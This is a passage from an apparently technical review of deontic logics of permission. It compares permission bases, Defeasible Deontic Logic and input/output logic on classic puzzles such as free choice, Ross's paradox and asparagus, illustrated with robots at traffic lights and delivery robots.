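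In this example, the designer can avoid the problem by replacing the second entry with "deliver the parcel and don't ring the bell". A robot can satisfy the original entry by not delivering at all, so without a condition that entry does not support permission to stay silent. The new wording does, so ringing is not obligatory to begin with. But designers will often need conditional entries, so an agent that relies on O* should work out its obligations again after fulfilling one.

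For the simple lists to which the shortcut applies, fulfilling a defeasible obligation never removes an entailed permission. This result is not in the paper either, but the proof is short. Suppose that, given ψ, φ is defeasibly obligatory and χ is permitted.

1. By the shortcut, some set M of entries is consistent with ψ and the known facts and, together with them, implies χ.
2. If M were inconsistent with φ, then M, ψ and the facts would imply ¬φ, and the premises would entail permission for ¬φ. But then φ would not be defeasibly obligatory.
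3. So M is consistent with ψ, φ and the facts, and still implies χ. Therefore χ is permitted given ψ and φ.

After delivering the parcel, the robot still has permission to ring and has gained permission not to ring. But acting on a mere permission can remove other permissions. A robot that may charge and may deliver, but can't do both, loses its permission to deliver when it charges. Ciabattoni and colleagues leave the general properties of their non-monotonic consequence relation to future work, so it remains open which laws O* obeys for every kind of list.

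## Tests on four known puzzles

Deontic logicians test new logics on a stock of puzzles called paradoxes. In each, a seemingly reasonable logic derives an unacceptable conclusion from a few ordinary sentences. Ciabattoni and colleagues test their logic on four. Free choice permission, Ross's paradox and a puzzle about eating asparagus cause problems for Åqvist's systems. The fourth puzzle, about contrary-to-duty obligations, causes problems for standard deontic logic, but Åqvist's systems handle it correctly.

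The premises in these tests state only the possibilities that each derivation needs. A designer usually knows of more, for example that one can eat asparagus with a fork, and adding such a fact may make a defeasible obligation lapse. This report therefore repeats the tests with premises stating that every relevant combination is possible. These calculations are not in the paper. They use the earlier shortcut, by which the premises entail permission for an act when some set of entries is consistent with the condition and the known facts, and implies the act when combined with them.

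The authors' copy of the paper has several misplaced negation signs in this part. Most are harmless, but one wrong step matters for the asparagus puzzle.

### Tea or coffee

A host who says "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that the guest may choose either. Von Wright made this observation about "you may work or relax", and Ciabattoni and colleagues take the tea and coffee version from the philosopher Hans Kamp. If this were a logical law, permission for "tea or coffee" would imply both permission for tea and permission for coffee.

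Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show what happens if one simply adds this law to a standard deontic logic:

1. Having tea implies having tea or robbing a bank.
2. In these logics, permission for an act carries over to whatever the act implies. So if you may have tea, you may have tea or rob a bank.
3. By the free choice law, you may rob a bank.

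If one thing were permitted, everything would then be permitted, and nothing could be obligatory. The same happens in any logic that allows step 2, however weak it is otherwise.

Ciabattoni and colleagues mention two further results. Permission for tea would give permission for tea and a robbery, because "tea" is equivalent to "tea with a robbery or tea without one". An obligation to have tea would become an obligation to have tea and rob a bank. Otherwise the guest would have permission for "no tea or no robbery" and so, by the free choice law, permission to skip the tea, which contradicts the obligation.

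They solve this by applying free choice only to entries on the list. In one version, whoever lists "tea or coffee" must also list "tea" and "coffee". In the other, listing "tea or coffee" makes each drink implicitly permitted. Step 2 then doesn't apply, since listing "tea" does not put "tea or robbery" on the list.

They give a model in which both versions hold and all three unwanted laws fail. In terms of drinks, the entries are "if there is a guest, tea or coffee", "if there is a guest, tea", "if there is a guest, coffee", and "honey". There are three situations, each with a guest. The first has tea and honey, the second has tea and coffee, and the third has none of these. The first two are best. Tea and coffee are each permitted, but coffee without tea is not, and neither is coffee with honey. Tea is obligatory in the plain sense, but tea and coffee together are not.

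This removes the paradox, but the logic doesn't derive the guest's choice from the host's words. If the list contains only "tea or coffee", the premises entail permission for "tea or coffee" but not permission for tea or permission for coffee. The designer has to write the choice into the list or adopt it as an extra premise.

Suppose that the designer lists "tea", "coffee" and "tea or coffee", as the first version requires, and that it is possible to have both drinks. The entries are consistent and together imply tea and coffee, so having both is permitted. No set of entries implies leaving one out, so O\*(tea and coffee/⊤) holds and the guest is obliged to drink both. In their example, Ciabattoni and colleagues find an obligation for the first alternative but not for both together. That result depends on their premises, which leave open whether the two can be combined.

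A fact that excludes having both ends this obligation. The designer can also change the entries:

| Entries | Can the guest have both? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tea; coffee; tea or coffee | yes | must have both |
| tea; coffee; tea or coffee | no | may pick, but must have one |
| tea without coffee; coffee without tea | yes | may pick, but must have exactly one |
| tea without coffee; coffee without tea; neither | yes | may have tea, coffee or nothing, but not both |

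The last list comes closest to what a host means by "you may eat an apple or a pear". It also avoids giving permission to eat both, a problem that Governatori and Rotolo mention but leave aside.

Governatori and Rotolo reject the free choice law for another reason. Etiquette allows a dinner guest to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating, so whether the guest may talk depends on whether he is eating. For strong permission, they accept a guarded law that lets one derive, from a permission for "p or q", permission for each part that nothing forbids. They also drop step 2, but still treat logically equivalent sentences alike.

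That combination still allows some of the permissions the guard was meant to block. "Tea" is equivalent to "tea with a cigar or tea without one". If nothing forbids either, a strong permission for tea becomes a strong permission for tea with a cigar, even though nobody considered cigars. An agent that needs permission to act would then be relying on the absence of a prohibition. △ avoids this because it depends on the exact wording.

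One can also keep free choice and change the underlying logic. Dong (2017), in *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, drops some classical rules for reasoning about actions, then considers cautious and rational monotony as ways to recover some of the lost inferences.

### Burning the letter

Alf Ross published a puzzle in the 1940s about mailing a letter. Mailing the letter implies mailing it or burning it, so in standard deontic logic and in Åqvist's systems, "You may mail the letter" implies "You may mail the letter or burn it". Delgrande gives the version for obligations, in which "You must mail the letter" implies "You must mail the letter or burn it". He explains that this seems wrong because someone who can't mail the letter could fulfil the derived obligation by burning it.

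In the permission-base logic, the inference fails for explicit permissions because listing "mail" is not the same as listing "mail or burn". It is valid for implicit permissions because a best situation in which someone mails the letter is also one in which someone mails or burns it.

Ciabattoni and colleagues add that △(mail) does not imply even an *implicit* permission to mail or burn. Their counterexample is a model in which nobody can mail the letter. If mailing is possible, Theorem 2 gives permission to mail, and permission to mail or burn follows, so Ross's inference holds.

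If only "mail" is on the list, the premises do not entail permission to burn the letter. A problem arises only if a robot checks whether it may "mail or burn" and then treats burning as one way of doing so. The robot should check the act it is about to perform.

The inference also holds for O\*. If mailing is defeasibly obligatory, so is mailing or burning, because any permission to do neither would include permission not to mail. But Delgrande's worry does not arise, because the derived obligation disappears as soon as burning would be the only way to meet it. Given that the letter is not mailed, the premises entail no permission for "mail or burn", and the entry "mail" does not help to derive one.

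This changes if the designer lists "mail or burn" alongside "mail", perhaps thinking the extra entry is redundant. If the letter is not mailed, the extra entry implies burning it, and no entry supports leaving it alone. The robot is then obliged to burn every letter it can't mail. Delgrande's logic gives a similar result. If "you should mail the letter" is the only rule, there is no preference about burning an unmailed letter, but adding "you should mail it or burn it" makes burning it better. He finds that reasonable, and it is reasonable for a rule that someone wrote deliberately.

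### Washing your fingers

Of the four puzzles, rankings handle contrary-to-duty obligations best. In James Forrester's example from 1984, Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Suppose Smith does kill Jones. Then he should kill him gently. Killing gently implies killing, so it follows in standard deontic logic that he should kill Jones, which contradicts the first norm.

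Ciabattoni and colleagues use table manners. You should not eat with your fingers, and if you do, you should wash them. Leaving asparagus aside for now, the list has two entries: "don't use your fingers" and "if you use your fingers, wash them". Suppose that every combination is possible, including using one's fingers and not washing them. There are then three levels:

1. Situations without eating by hand satisfy both entries.
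2. Eating by hand and washing satisfies only the second.
3. Eating by hand without washing satisfies neither.

Using one's fingers is defeasibly prohibited. If someone has used them, the first level is no longer available, and washing is defeasibly obligatory. This agrees with the paper's result. Neither the extra possibilities nor the asparagus entry that the paper also puts on the list makes a difference.

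Parent describes a rule that a cottage should have no fence, but that any fence should be white. Some earlier logics could no longer derive "no fence" once there was a fence, so they could not record the violation. In the permission-base logic, the second norm is conditional on there being a fence, while the first has the condition ⊤ and still holds when there is one.

But the agent should put into the condition only what it can no longer change. P(φ/φ) is true whenever φ is possible, and Ciabattoni and colleagues define ♢φ as P(φ/φ). An agent that put its own plan into the condition would therefore find any possible plan permitted. For example, given that it kills Jones, it would be permitted to kill Jones.

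In a related puzzle, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, you ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you should tell him, and if you don't help, you shouldn't tell him. With these three sentences as entries and all combinations of helping and telling possible, helping and telling are both obligatory, and not telling is obligatory given that you don't help. Delgrande's logic gives the same answers because its ranking is identical here. It compares the sets of rules that situations violate, while a permission base compares the sets of entries that they satisfy. Given the same sentences, both methods produce the same ranking unless one rule overrides another.

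### Asparagus

In John Horty's puzzle, you should not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you should. The puzzle has the same form as the washing puzzle, except that the second norm is an exception instead of a remedy.

As in the example of the polluted weekend, a logic based on a single ranking then implies that the exception ought not to occur. That did little harm when the exception was an emergency, but here it means that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and quotes Horty, who doubts that a plate of cold asparagus should force us to consider less than ideal situations.

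Let f mean that one eats with one's fingers and a that one is eating asparagus. Ciabattoni and colleagues list ¬f and a → f, and add two premises: ♢¬f and ♢(f ∧ a). They want three results:

- F\*(f/⊤): eating with one's fingers is prohibited in general.
- O\*(f/a): it is obligatory with asparagus.
- Not F\*(a/⊤): asparagus is not prohibited.

Theorem 2 gives permission for ¬f in general and for f given a. A model with two situations, one with asparagus and fingers and one with neither, shows that the opposite permissions do not follow. The second situation is better because it satisfies both entries, while the first satisfies only a → f. This establishes the first two results.

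For the third result, the paper claims that the premises entail permission for asparagus. They don't, because in the same two-situation model the only best situation has no asparagus. The result is still correct, because a prohibition on asparagus would require the premises to entail permission to do without it, and they leave open whether doing without it is possible. In a model where asparagus is on the plate in every situation and one can eat it by hand or with a fork, both premises hold and nobody has permission to avoid it.

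So the solution depends on what the premises leave out. The next table adds two facts that hold at most dinner tables:

| Possibility added | Fingers prohibited in general? | Fingers obligatory with asparagus? | Asparagus prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the paper's premises) | yes | yes | no |
| asparagus without fingers | yes | no | no |
| neither asparagus nor fingers | yes | yes | yes |
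| both of these | yes | no | yes |

If it is possible to eat asparagus with a fork, the entry ¬f permits doing so, by Theorem 2. Eating it with fingers is then permitted but no longer obligatory. If it is possible to avoid both asparagus and eating with fingers, doing so satisfies both entries, which together imply ¬a. Avoiding asparagus is therefore permitted, but nothing supports eating it, so the unwanted prohibition returns.

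Losing the obligation is defensible, since the entries are permissions. The designer allowed people to keep their fingers out of their food under any condition, and separately allowed fingers for asparagus, so diners may do either. The ban on asparagus is harder to defend. A conditional entry is true whenever its condition is false, so satisfying both "if there is asparagus, use your fingers" and "don't use your fingers" requires having no asparagus. The same mechanism gives the right answer about washing, because the condition of the second entry there is a violation, which one should avoid. A permission base doesn't distinguish conditions that are violations from those that are exceptions.

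No list using only the atomic sentences a and f can give all three results if all four combinations are possible. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows this. Suppose such a list exists.

1. Since f is prohibited in general, some consistent set of entries implies ¬f. This set can't be consistent with a, or ¬f would be permitted given a, and f would not be obligatory there. So it implies ¬a, and avoiding asparagus is permitted.
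2. Since asparagus is not prohibited, eating it must be permitted too. So some consistent set L of entries implies a.
3. L does not imply f, or f would be permitted in general. It does not imply ¬f either, or ¬f would be permitted given a. So L is true both when one eats asparagus by hand and when one eats it some other way.
4. Since f is obligatory given a, some set N of entries is consistent with a and implies f together with it. N is therefore true when one eats asparagus by hand.
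5. L and N are both true in that situation, so they are consistent. Together they imply f, so f is permitted in general after all, which contradicts the first result.

Adding a third atomic sentence can avoid this proof. Let x mean that the radio is on. The entries "no asparagus and no fingers", "asparagus and x", and "not x, and if there is asparagus, use your fingers" produce all three results. The second and third entries can't both be true, so the logic never combines them. No designer would write such a list. More natural lists fail because, if a guest may have asparagus and must then use his fingers, he uses his fingers in at least one acceptable dinner, so "never use your fingers" can't be true of all acceptable dinners.

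### Rewriting the general rule

The obvious repair is to write the exception into the general entry, so that the entries become "if there is no asparagus, don't use your fingers" and "if there is asparagus, use your fingers". If every combination is possible, using one's fingers is then obligatory with asparagus and prohibited without it, and asparagus itself is not prohibited. But the general prohibition F\*(f/⊤) no longer holds, because the two entries imply only that one uses one's fingers exactly when there is asparagus.

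This is the *drowning problem*, in which an exception makes the general norm disappear even when the exception does not apply. Parent distinguishes it from an older problem of the same name, where something exceptional in one respect loses its other properties too. Horty's full example includes the rule "put your napkin on your lap", which still applies when asparagus is served. The permission base preserves this obligation if the rule is a separate entry, because the rule is consistent with asparagus and with either way of eating it. The obligation would be lost only if the designer merged it into the rewritten rule, as in "if there is no asparagus, use your napkin and not your fingers".

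Delgrande's method makes the same repair automatically, as in the first-aid example. He uses pizza instead of asparagus, with the rules "don't eat with your hands" and "if you are eating pizza, eat with your hands". One rule overrides another if its condition is more specific and the two can't both be followed. The general rule therefore becomes "if you are not eating pizza, don't eat with your hands". Eating pizza by hand is then exactly as good as eating something else with cutlery, and the rules don't imply a ban on pizza.

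The general rule drowns here too. Delgrande introduces his approach with the example of someone eating out on a Thursday, and writes that the best outcome is not to eat with the hands. His definitions don't give that result, because in some of the best Thursday situations the person eats pizza by hand. The result follows only if one adds that there is no pizza.

Parent considers this a serious drawback for checking compliance with a norm, because the norm has to hold before anyone can violate it. Delgrande could answer that he is asking for the best outcome one can reach in given circumstances, not trying to derive obligations. The original rule also remains in the rule set, where a compliance checker can consult it. A permission base lacks this fallback because it contains only permissions, with no prohibitions for the checker to consult.

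Overriding can also remove a prohibition that should stand. Suppose Forrester's second norm is written as "if Smith kills Jones, he should kill him and do it gently". Its condition is more specific than that of "don't kill", and Smith can't follow both norms, so on Delgrande's definition it overrides the ban on killing. The ban then becomes "if Smith does not kill, he should not kill", which is trivially true, and a gentle murder counts as just as good as no murder. Parent therefore adds a requirement, due to Tan and van der Torre, that the condition of the overriding norm must be compatible with following the general one. The pizza example meets this requirement, but the killing example doesn't. In a permission base no norm overrides another, so killing stays prohibited under either wording of the second norm.

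Parent's own solution keeps the general rule by ranking situations both by ideality, using Delgrande's method, and by normality, using a separate set of statements about what is normally the case. To evaluate an obligation, one compares only the most normal situations where the person complies and the most normal ones where he doesn't. If asparagus is normally not served, one judges the ban on eating with one's fingers by ordinary dinners, where doing so is a violation. When asparagus is served, one compares asparagus dinners, and those where one eats with one's fingers are better. Asparagus is not prohibited, because eating it by hand is as good as anything else. The napkin rule also carries over to asparagus dinners.

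All the results that Horty asked for can be obtained, but the designer has to supply more information. Parent's proof that an overridden rule survives assumes that the designer has stated, for each overriding rule, that its condition normally does not hold. This assumption seems reasonable for prohibitions but would be a bad basis for permissions, since a robot should not cross just because vehicles normally don't come from the right. Ciabattoni and colleagues leave reasoning about what is typical for future work on their own logic.

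Until then, the designer has to choose between lists. The next table gives the results for four lists when all combinations are possible. "Either" means the agent has permission both to do the act and to refrain from it, and "neither" means it has permission for neither.

| Entries | Fingers, in general | Fingers, given asparagus | Asparagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬f; a → f | prohibited | either | prohibited |
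| ¬f; a → f; a | either | either | either |
| ¬a → ¬f; a → f | neither | obligatory | neither |
| ¬a → ¬f; a → f; a; ¬a | either | obligatory | either |

All four lists prohibit eating with fingers when there is no asparagus. Under the third list, a serving robot could neither serve asparagus nor leave it out, because it has permission for neither. The last list has the most sensible norms for each kind of dinner, but it lacks the general prohibition. A robot that uses it should check the plate for asparagus before choosing fingers or fork, because neither is permitted both with and without asparagus.

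## Permissions as rules and exceptions: defeasible deontic logic and input/output logic

In a permission base, a designer has to write each exception into every entry it limits. Legal texts usually state exceptions separately. One section of a statute bans an activity, another allows it for licence holders, and lawyers work out which section prevails. Two families of logic copy this arrangement by treating norms as rules that can block or override each other: Defeasible Deontic Logic, to which Governatori and colleagues added permissions, and input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000.

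### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in Defeasible Deontic Logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation. The facts describe the situation, for example that the light is green. They may also include obligations and permissions that someone takes as given. Rules come in three types:

- A *strict rule* has no exceptions. Whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion, as in "an ambulance is a vehicle".
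- A *defeasible rule* supports its conclusion unless a competing rule prevents it. "Order ⇒O pay" means that someone who places an order is obliged to pay, and "green ⇒P cross" means that crossing is permitted when the light is green.
- A *defeater*, written with the arrow ⇝, can prevent a conclusion but not establish one.

The priority relation determines which of two conflicting rules is stronger. To keep their system simple, Governatori and colleagues use only defeasible rules and defeaters.

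The conclusion of a simple rule is an atomic sentence or the negation of one. A rule therefore cannot have "mail or burn the letter" as its conclusion, so Ross's paradox does not arise. For the same reason, the logic does not represent crossing slowly as a way of crossing. If permission for one should imply permission for the other, the designer must add a rule to that effect, which is possible because conditions may mention obligations and permissions.

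### Proving an obligation or a permission

Suppose that the facts don't already settle whether φ is obligatory. To prove that it is, one proceeds as follows:

1. Find an obligation rule for φ whose conditions all hold.
2. Collect all rules for ¬φ, whatever their type.
3. For each of these, show either that one of its conditions fails or that a stronger rule for φ, whose own conditions hold, beats it. Only an obligation rule can beat a permissive rule or a defeater.

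The proof of a permission starts from a permissive rule instead. Step 2 then collects only obligation rules, because permission to cross doesn't conflict with permission to wait. In step 3, a rule of any type can beat these obligation rules.

A rule other than the one found in step 1 can beat an opposing rule, so two permits can together beat two bans even if neither permit is stronger than both bans.

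The robot at the intersection could have these three rules:

- r1: ⇒O ¬cross. Crossing is forbidden by default.
- r2: green ⇒P cross. Crossing is permitted on green.
- r3: ambulance ⇒O ¬cross. Crossing is forbidden when an ambulance approaches.

The designer ranks r2 above r1, and r3 above r2.

| Facts | Permission to cross? | Obligation not to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| green | yes | no |
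| green, ambulance | no | yes |

Without any facts, r1 applies and r2 does not, so crossing is banned. When the light is green, r2 supports crossing. The only active rule against crossing is r1, which is weaker than r2, so the robot may cross. The ban no longer holds because it would need an active obligation rule stronger than r2. When the ambulance approaches, r3 becomes active and meets that condition, so crossing is banned again. The robot also loses its permission to cross because no rule for crossing is stronger than r3.

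If the designer forgets to rank r3 against r2, the two rules block each other. The robot then has neither a permission to cross nor an obligation not to, so a robot that needs permission stays where it is. If the designer forgets to rank r2 above r1, the robot never crosses. Missing priorities therefore make such a robot too passive, but a wrong priority (r2 above r3) would let it cross in front of the ambulance.

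The robot also lacks permission to wait. In this logic, only permissive rules and, in one version, defeaters can establish a strong permission, so an obligation to wait doesn't establish one. The designer can either let the robot act on obligations as well as permissions or add the rule "⇒P ¬cross".

### The same ambulance in a permission base

Adding "if an ambulance is approaching, wait" to a permission base would not remove the robot's permission to cross on green, so the designer would have to edit the entry that grants it.

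With rules, someone can add r3 without editing r2. This helps when several people maintain a long rule set, because the author of the ambulance rule doesn't have to find every rule that permits crossing. Even an unranked ban blocks them all. But a carelessly worded ban also blocks them, so a user may lose a permission they rely on even though nobody changed the rule that granted it.

The two approaches also treat missing information differently. In Defeasible Deontic Logic, a factual condition fails if it isn't among the facts. A robot with a broken microphone has no fact about an ambulance, so r3 doesn't apply and the robot crosses. With the edited entry "if the light is green and no ambulance is approaching, cross", the robot crosses only if it knows that no ambulance is approaching. A designer can get the same result from rules by adding "¬ambulance" to the conditions of r2, but must then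 write exceptions by hand again.

Ciabattoni and colleagues remark that their work has no obvious connection with this tradition, which deals with exceptions and conflicts between norms rather than incomplete lists. The approaches are somewhat similar, since r1 bans crossing by default, as prohibitive closure does for every act. However, a rule like r1 covers only acts that the designer thought of, and prohibitive closure matters most for acts the designer did not foresee.

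### Does compliance leave other obligations alone?

Governatori and colleagues mention that Defeasible Logic is cumulative, so adding a proved conclusion to the facts does not change the other conclusions. This is close to cautious monotony, understood as a rule about belief. The following example, which is not in their article, shows that an agent may still lose other obligations when it *fulfils* one.

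A delivery robot has the rules "⇒O deliver", "⇒O ring" and "deliver ⇒P ¬ring". Before the delivery, the third rule doesn't apply, so the robot must deliver and must ring. Once "deliver" is a fact, the third rule permits the robot not to ring. No stronger obligation rule overrides this permission, so the robot no longer has to ring. Adding "it is obligatory to deliver" to the facts would not trigger the third rule, because the rule requires the delivery itself.

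O\* fails in much the same way, but the designer can see the cause more easily. The third rule is an explicit, presumably intentional, exception for robots that have delivered.

### Two ways to write a permission

A second obligation rule can't properly express an exception that permits an action without requiring it. Suppose r1 forbids U-turns at traffic lights, but a sign at some lights permits them. We could write the exception as r2, an obligation rule for making a U-turn where the sign is present. If neither rule is stronger, we can conclude only that nothing establishes a ban, which is less than the explicit permission the sign gives. If r2 is stronger, drivers who see the sign *must* turn round.

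Governatori and colleagues offer two better encodings of strong permission. A permissive rule, such as "sign ⇒P U-turn", supports the permission directly. A defeater, "sign ⇝ U-turn", blocks the ban on U-turns without supporting the turn itself. To derive a permission from a defeater, they change one definition so that defeaters can establish permissions. One version uses both permissive rules and defeaters for this, and another uses defeaters alone.

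The two encodings then behave almost identically. Both attack opposing obligations and can be attacked by them, and neither conflicts with other permissions. The main difference is that only permissive rules can contain an ordered sequence. For example, "⇒P lift ⊙ ramp" permits a hospital robot to take the lift and, if the lift is forbidden (such as during a fire alarm), to take the ramp.

They model a section of US copyright law that lets a copyright owner, before final judgment, choose statutory damages instead of actual damages. Their rule permits "actual damages ⊙ statutory damages". By their definitions, however, the second permission holds only if the logic refutes the first. An owner entitled to actual damages would then have no strong permission to choose statutory damages, although the section gives her that choice. Two separate permissive rules would fit the text better.

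Sequences work better for obligations, where violating one item brings the next into force. In "invoice ⇒O pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest", a customer who misses the first two steps but completes the third still complies with the contract. If the designer had written three separate rules, the same customer would have violated two of them. Sequences are a compact way to write contrary-to-duty obligations, and they distinguish a repaired violation from an unrepaired one.

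### Weak permission and computation

An act is weakly permitted in this system if one can prove that the obligation to refrain from it does not hold. Lacking a proof of that obligation is not enough. For example, if the only rule for the obligation has that same obligation as its condition, the logic can prove neither that the obligation holds nor that it does not, so the act is not weakly permitted.

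If the facts and priorities are consistent, every strongly permitted or obligatory act is also weakly permitted. Weak permissions can also come from conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither has priority. In an emergency, a driver then has weak permission to enter and weak permission to stay out.

Governatori and colleagues let only strong permissions, not weak ones, trigger rules that have "φ is permitted" as a condition, though they mention that this requirement could easily be relaxed. Their choice suits an agent that needs permission to act, because otherwise the agent could derive a further permission from a gap in the rules.

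They also prove that an algorithm can find all provable and refutable obligations and permissions in time proportional to the size of the theory, measured as the number of rules plus the number of literal occurrences. The algorithm simplifies the theory as it runs. For example, if the light is green, it deletes "green" from the conditions of every rule and discards rules that require the light not to be green. When a rule has no conditions left and the rules that conflict with it are defeated, the algorithm records the conclusion and simplifies again. Each deletion is permanent, so the number of literals and rules bounds the total work. However, this measure of size omits the priority pairs, which can far outnumber the rules.

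### When obligations conflict

It is debatable whether a conflict should create permissions at all. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, discusses Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship operating in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law obliges ships to assist a nearby vessel in distress, but an Italian decree banned Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in certain waters. In his version, a further norm requires any ship that is permitted not to assist to alert the authorities and keep clear.

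Suppose that neither of the first two norms takes precedence. If the conflict yields a weak permission not to assist, the ship must leave the area, and a captain who stays to help breaks the law. If the conflict yields nothing, there is no duty to leave. (An Italian tribunal later decided that maritime law prevailed in this case.)

Governatori then asks whether standard methods of non-monotonic reasoning can deliver the weak permissions. He writes weak permission as a rule of logic programming: φ is weakly permitted if the obligation to do ¬φ is not derivable. He writes the conflict as two rules, each of which makes one act obligatory unless the opposite is obligatory. Three well-known ways of interpreting such rules all fail to give a weak permission for either act:

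- *Well-founded semantics* allows statements to be true, false or undefined. Each obligation depends on the failure of the other, so both remain undefined. The weak permissions require an obligation to be false, so they are undefined too.
- *Stable semantics* looks for complete, self-supporting sets of conclusions. There are two. In one the ship must assist and has weak permission to assist, and in the other it must not assist and has weak permission not to. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in both sets, which includes neither permission.
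- *Grounded semantics* compares arguments, accepting only those that it can defend starting from unattacked ones. The arguments for the two obligations attack each other, and each also attacks the weak permission for the opposite act. No argument is free from attack, so the semantics accepts none of them.

Defeasible Deontic Logic gives a different answer because it treats an undecided conflict as proof that neither obligation holds, so both weak permissions follow.

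The result is a problem only for those who want a conflict to produce weak permissions, and Governatori presents drawing no conclusion as a legitimate option. An agent that acts only on strong permissions does not use weak ones directly, but it can still run into the problem if it has a rule, such as the duty to keep clear, that depends on whether another obligation holds. The designer then has to decide how to interpret an unresolved conflict, though the chosen software may already have a fixed interpretation built in.

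### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires or permits. The pairs are neither true nor false. They work like a machine that takes in facts and puts out norms for the situation. For a set G of obligations, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Take everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect x from each pair (a, x) in G whose condition a is among these consequences.
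3. Take everything that follows from what was collected.

Let out(G) be the set of all pairs (a, x) such that x comes out when a goes in. Makinson and van der Torre used this in 2003 to define three kinds of permission, which Governatori and colleagues also describe. If H is the set of explicit permissions, then x is permitted given a in the following senses:

- *Negative permission*: (a, ¬x) ∉ out(G). The obligations don't forbid x.
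- *Static positive permission*: (a, x) ∈ out(G ∪ {(c, d)}) for some (c, d) in H. If one treats a single explicit permission as though it were an obligation, x comes out.
- *Dynamic positive permission*: (c, ¬d) ∈ out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some static permission (c, d) with a consistent condition c. If somebody banned x given a, the ban would also forbid something that is already permitted.

For example, suppose the robot must never cross without its lights on, so G contains only (⊤, cross → lights). The only explicit permission is (green, cross), and we assume the traffic light shows one colour at a time.

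| Act | Condition | Static | Dynamic | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | green | yes | yes | yes |
| cross | green and rain | yes | yes | yes |
| turn on the lights | green | yes | yes | yes |
| cross | none | no | yes | yes |
| cross | red | no | no | yes |
| cross without lights | green | no | no | no |

Static permission works forwards, deriving what follows from an explicit permission combined with obligations. At a green light, the explicit permission contributes "cross" and the obligation contributes "cross → lights", which together imply "lights". The robot therefore has permission to turn on its lights, although no explicit permission mentions them.

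An action is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would contradict an explicit permission. An unconditional ban on crossing would forbid the robot to cross on green, which is explicitly permitted, so crossing is dynamically permitted unconditionally. This protects the explicit permission against a future legislator, but the robot should not treat the dynamic permission as permission to cross whatever the light shows. It should act on the static permissions. Likewise, a permission base that contains only "if the light is green, cross" does not entail permission to cross under the condition ⊤.

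(Governatori and colleagues state the dynamic test with explicit permissions in place of static ones. That would change the second row, since a ban on crossing in the rain doesn't forbid crossing on green in general.)

### Using one permission at a time

In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) study negative and static permission, which they call "weak" and "strong", for a family of input/output logics. They keep the restriction that only one explicit permission may be used to derive a strong permission. So if Alice may drink and may drive, it doesn't follow that she may drink and drive.

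A permission base has no such restriction. It combines any entries that can be true together, which is why the laboratory robot could open both doors of the airlock. Static permission would not allow this on the basis of two separate permissions. But the restriction has a drawback, because it means a robot that may enter the ward and may carry medicine has no permission to carry medicine into the ward.

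Hansen proposes a compromise in which permissions combine as long as they are jointly consistent. As Olszewski and colleagues explain it, Alice could then drink and take a taxi, but could not drink and drive. Drinking and driving are logically consistent, though, so the proposal gives this result only if the norms or facts rule out the combination. A permission base needs the same kind of information to keep the airlock safe.

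Combining even one permission with obligations can produce wrong conclusions. Olszewski and colleagues consider someone with Luxembourgish and Polish citizenship. Luxembourg obliges its citizens to vote in European elections, Poland merely permits it, and nobody may vote twice. A logic that combines norms freely implies that the dual citizen may vote both as a Luxembourger and as a Pole. Some input/output logics prevent this by combining norms only when their conditions and contents are jointly consistent.

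Logics of permission also differ on whether permission for an act extends to whatever the act implies. The article adapts an example from Fred Feldman in which a patient may take two medicines together, but the first is dangerous without the second. Olszewski and colleagues recommend a logic that doesn't derive permission to take the first medicine from permission to take both. A permission base does derive it, but doesn't derive permission to take the first medicine *without* the second. A robot nurse can use either logic safely if it checks the complete treatment, but it needs the stricter one if it checks only the act of giving the first medicine.

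### What one can prove about strong permission

The main results of Olszewski and colleagues are sets of inference rules that produce exactly the strong permissions in seven of the sixteen logics they survey. Each rule for obligations becomes a rule for permissions when one premise and the conclusion are changed to permissions and any other premises remain obligations.

The difficulty is showing that these rules derive every strong permission. Each strong permission must be derived using only one explicit permission, but a proof might use that permission twice, in separate branches. When the branches meet, the next step would have two permissions as premises, which the rules don't allow. The method therefore works whenever one can rewrite every proof to use each premise at most once.

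Reasoning by cases can make such a rewriting impossible. From the norms (a, x), (b, y) and (c, z), one can derive

(a ∨ (b ∧ c), x ∨ (y ∧ z)).

The proof first combines (a, x) with (b, y), then combines (a, x) with (c, z), and then joins the results. In two of the logics, there is no general way to avoid using (a, x) twice. Other rules might still capture strong permission in those logics, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

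For weak permission, they prove that certain rules are correct but not that no others are needed. Weak permission depends on an obligation *not* being derivable, and input/output logic has no counter-models to show this as simply as a ranking does. They suggest that designers explain why something isn't obligatory by pointing to an explicit permission instead.

They also show that every obligation is strongly permitted, which is not the case in Defeasible Deontic Logic, and that if the norms are coherent, every strong permission is also a weak one. A logic that derives more obligations produces more strong permissions and fewer weak ones, so it gives more freedom to an agent that acts on strong permissions and less to one that acts on weak permissions.

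### Permissions that override obligations

In the input/output logics described so far, a permission does not cancel an obligation. Olszewski and colleagues make this possible by defining x as *obligatory with exceptions* if x is obligatory in the ordinary sense and ¬x is not strongly permitted. If parking is forbidden but a permission allows it at weekends, the ban holds on Monday but not on Saturday.

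Adding permissions can remove such obligations but, unlike with O\*, never create them. The definition has the same difficulty with the ambulance. The default ban and the permission to cross on green work as intended, but given a green light and an ambulance, crossing is still strongly permitted, so the extra ban has no effect. A permission always overrides a prohibition here because Olszewski and colleagues leave priorities for later work. The designer again has to write "and no ambulance" into the permission.

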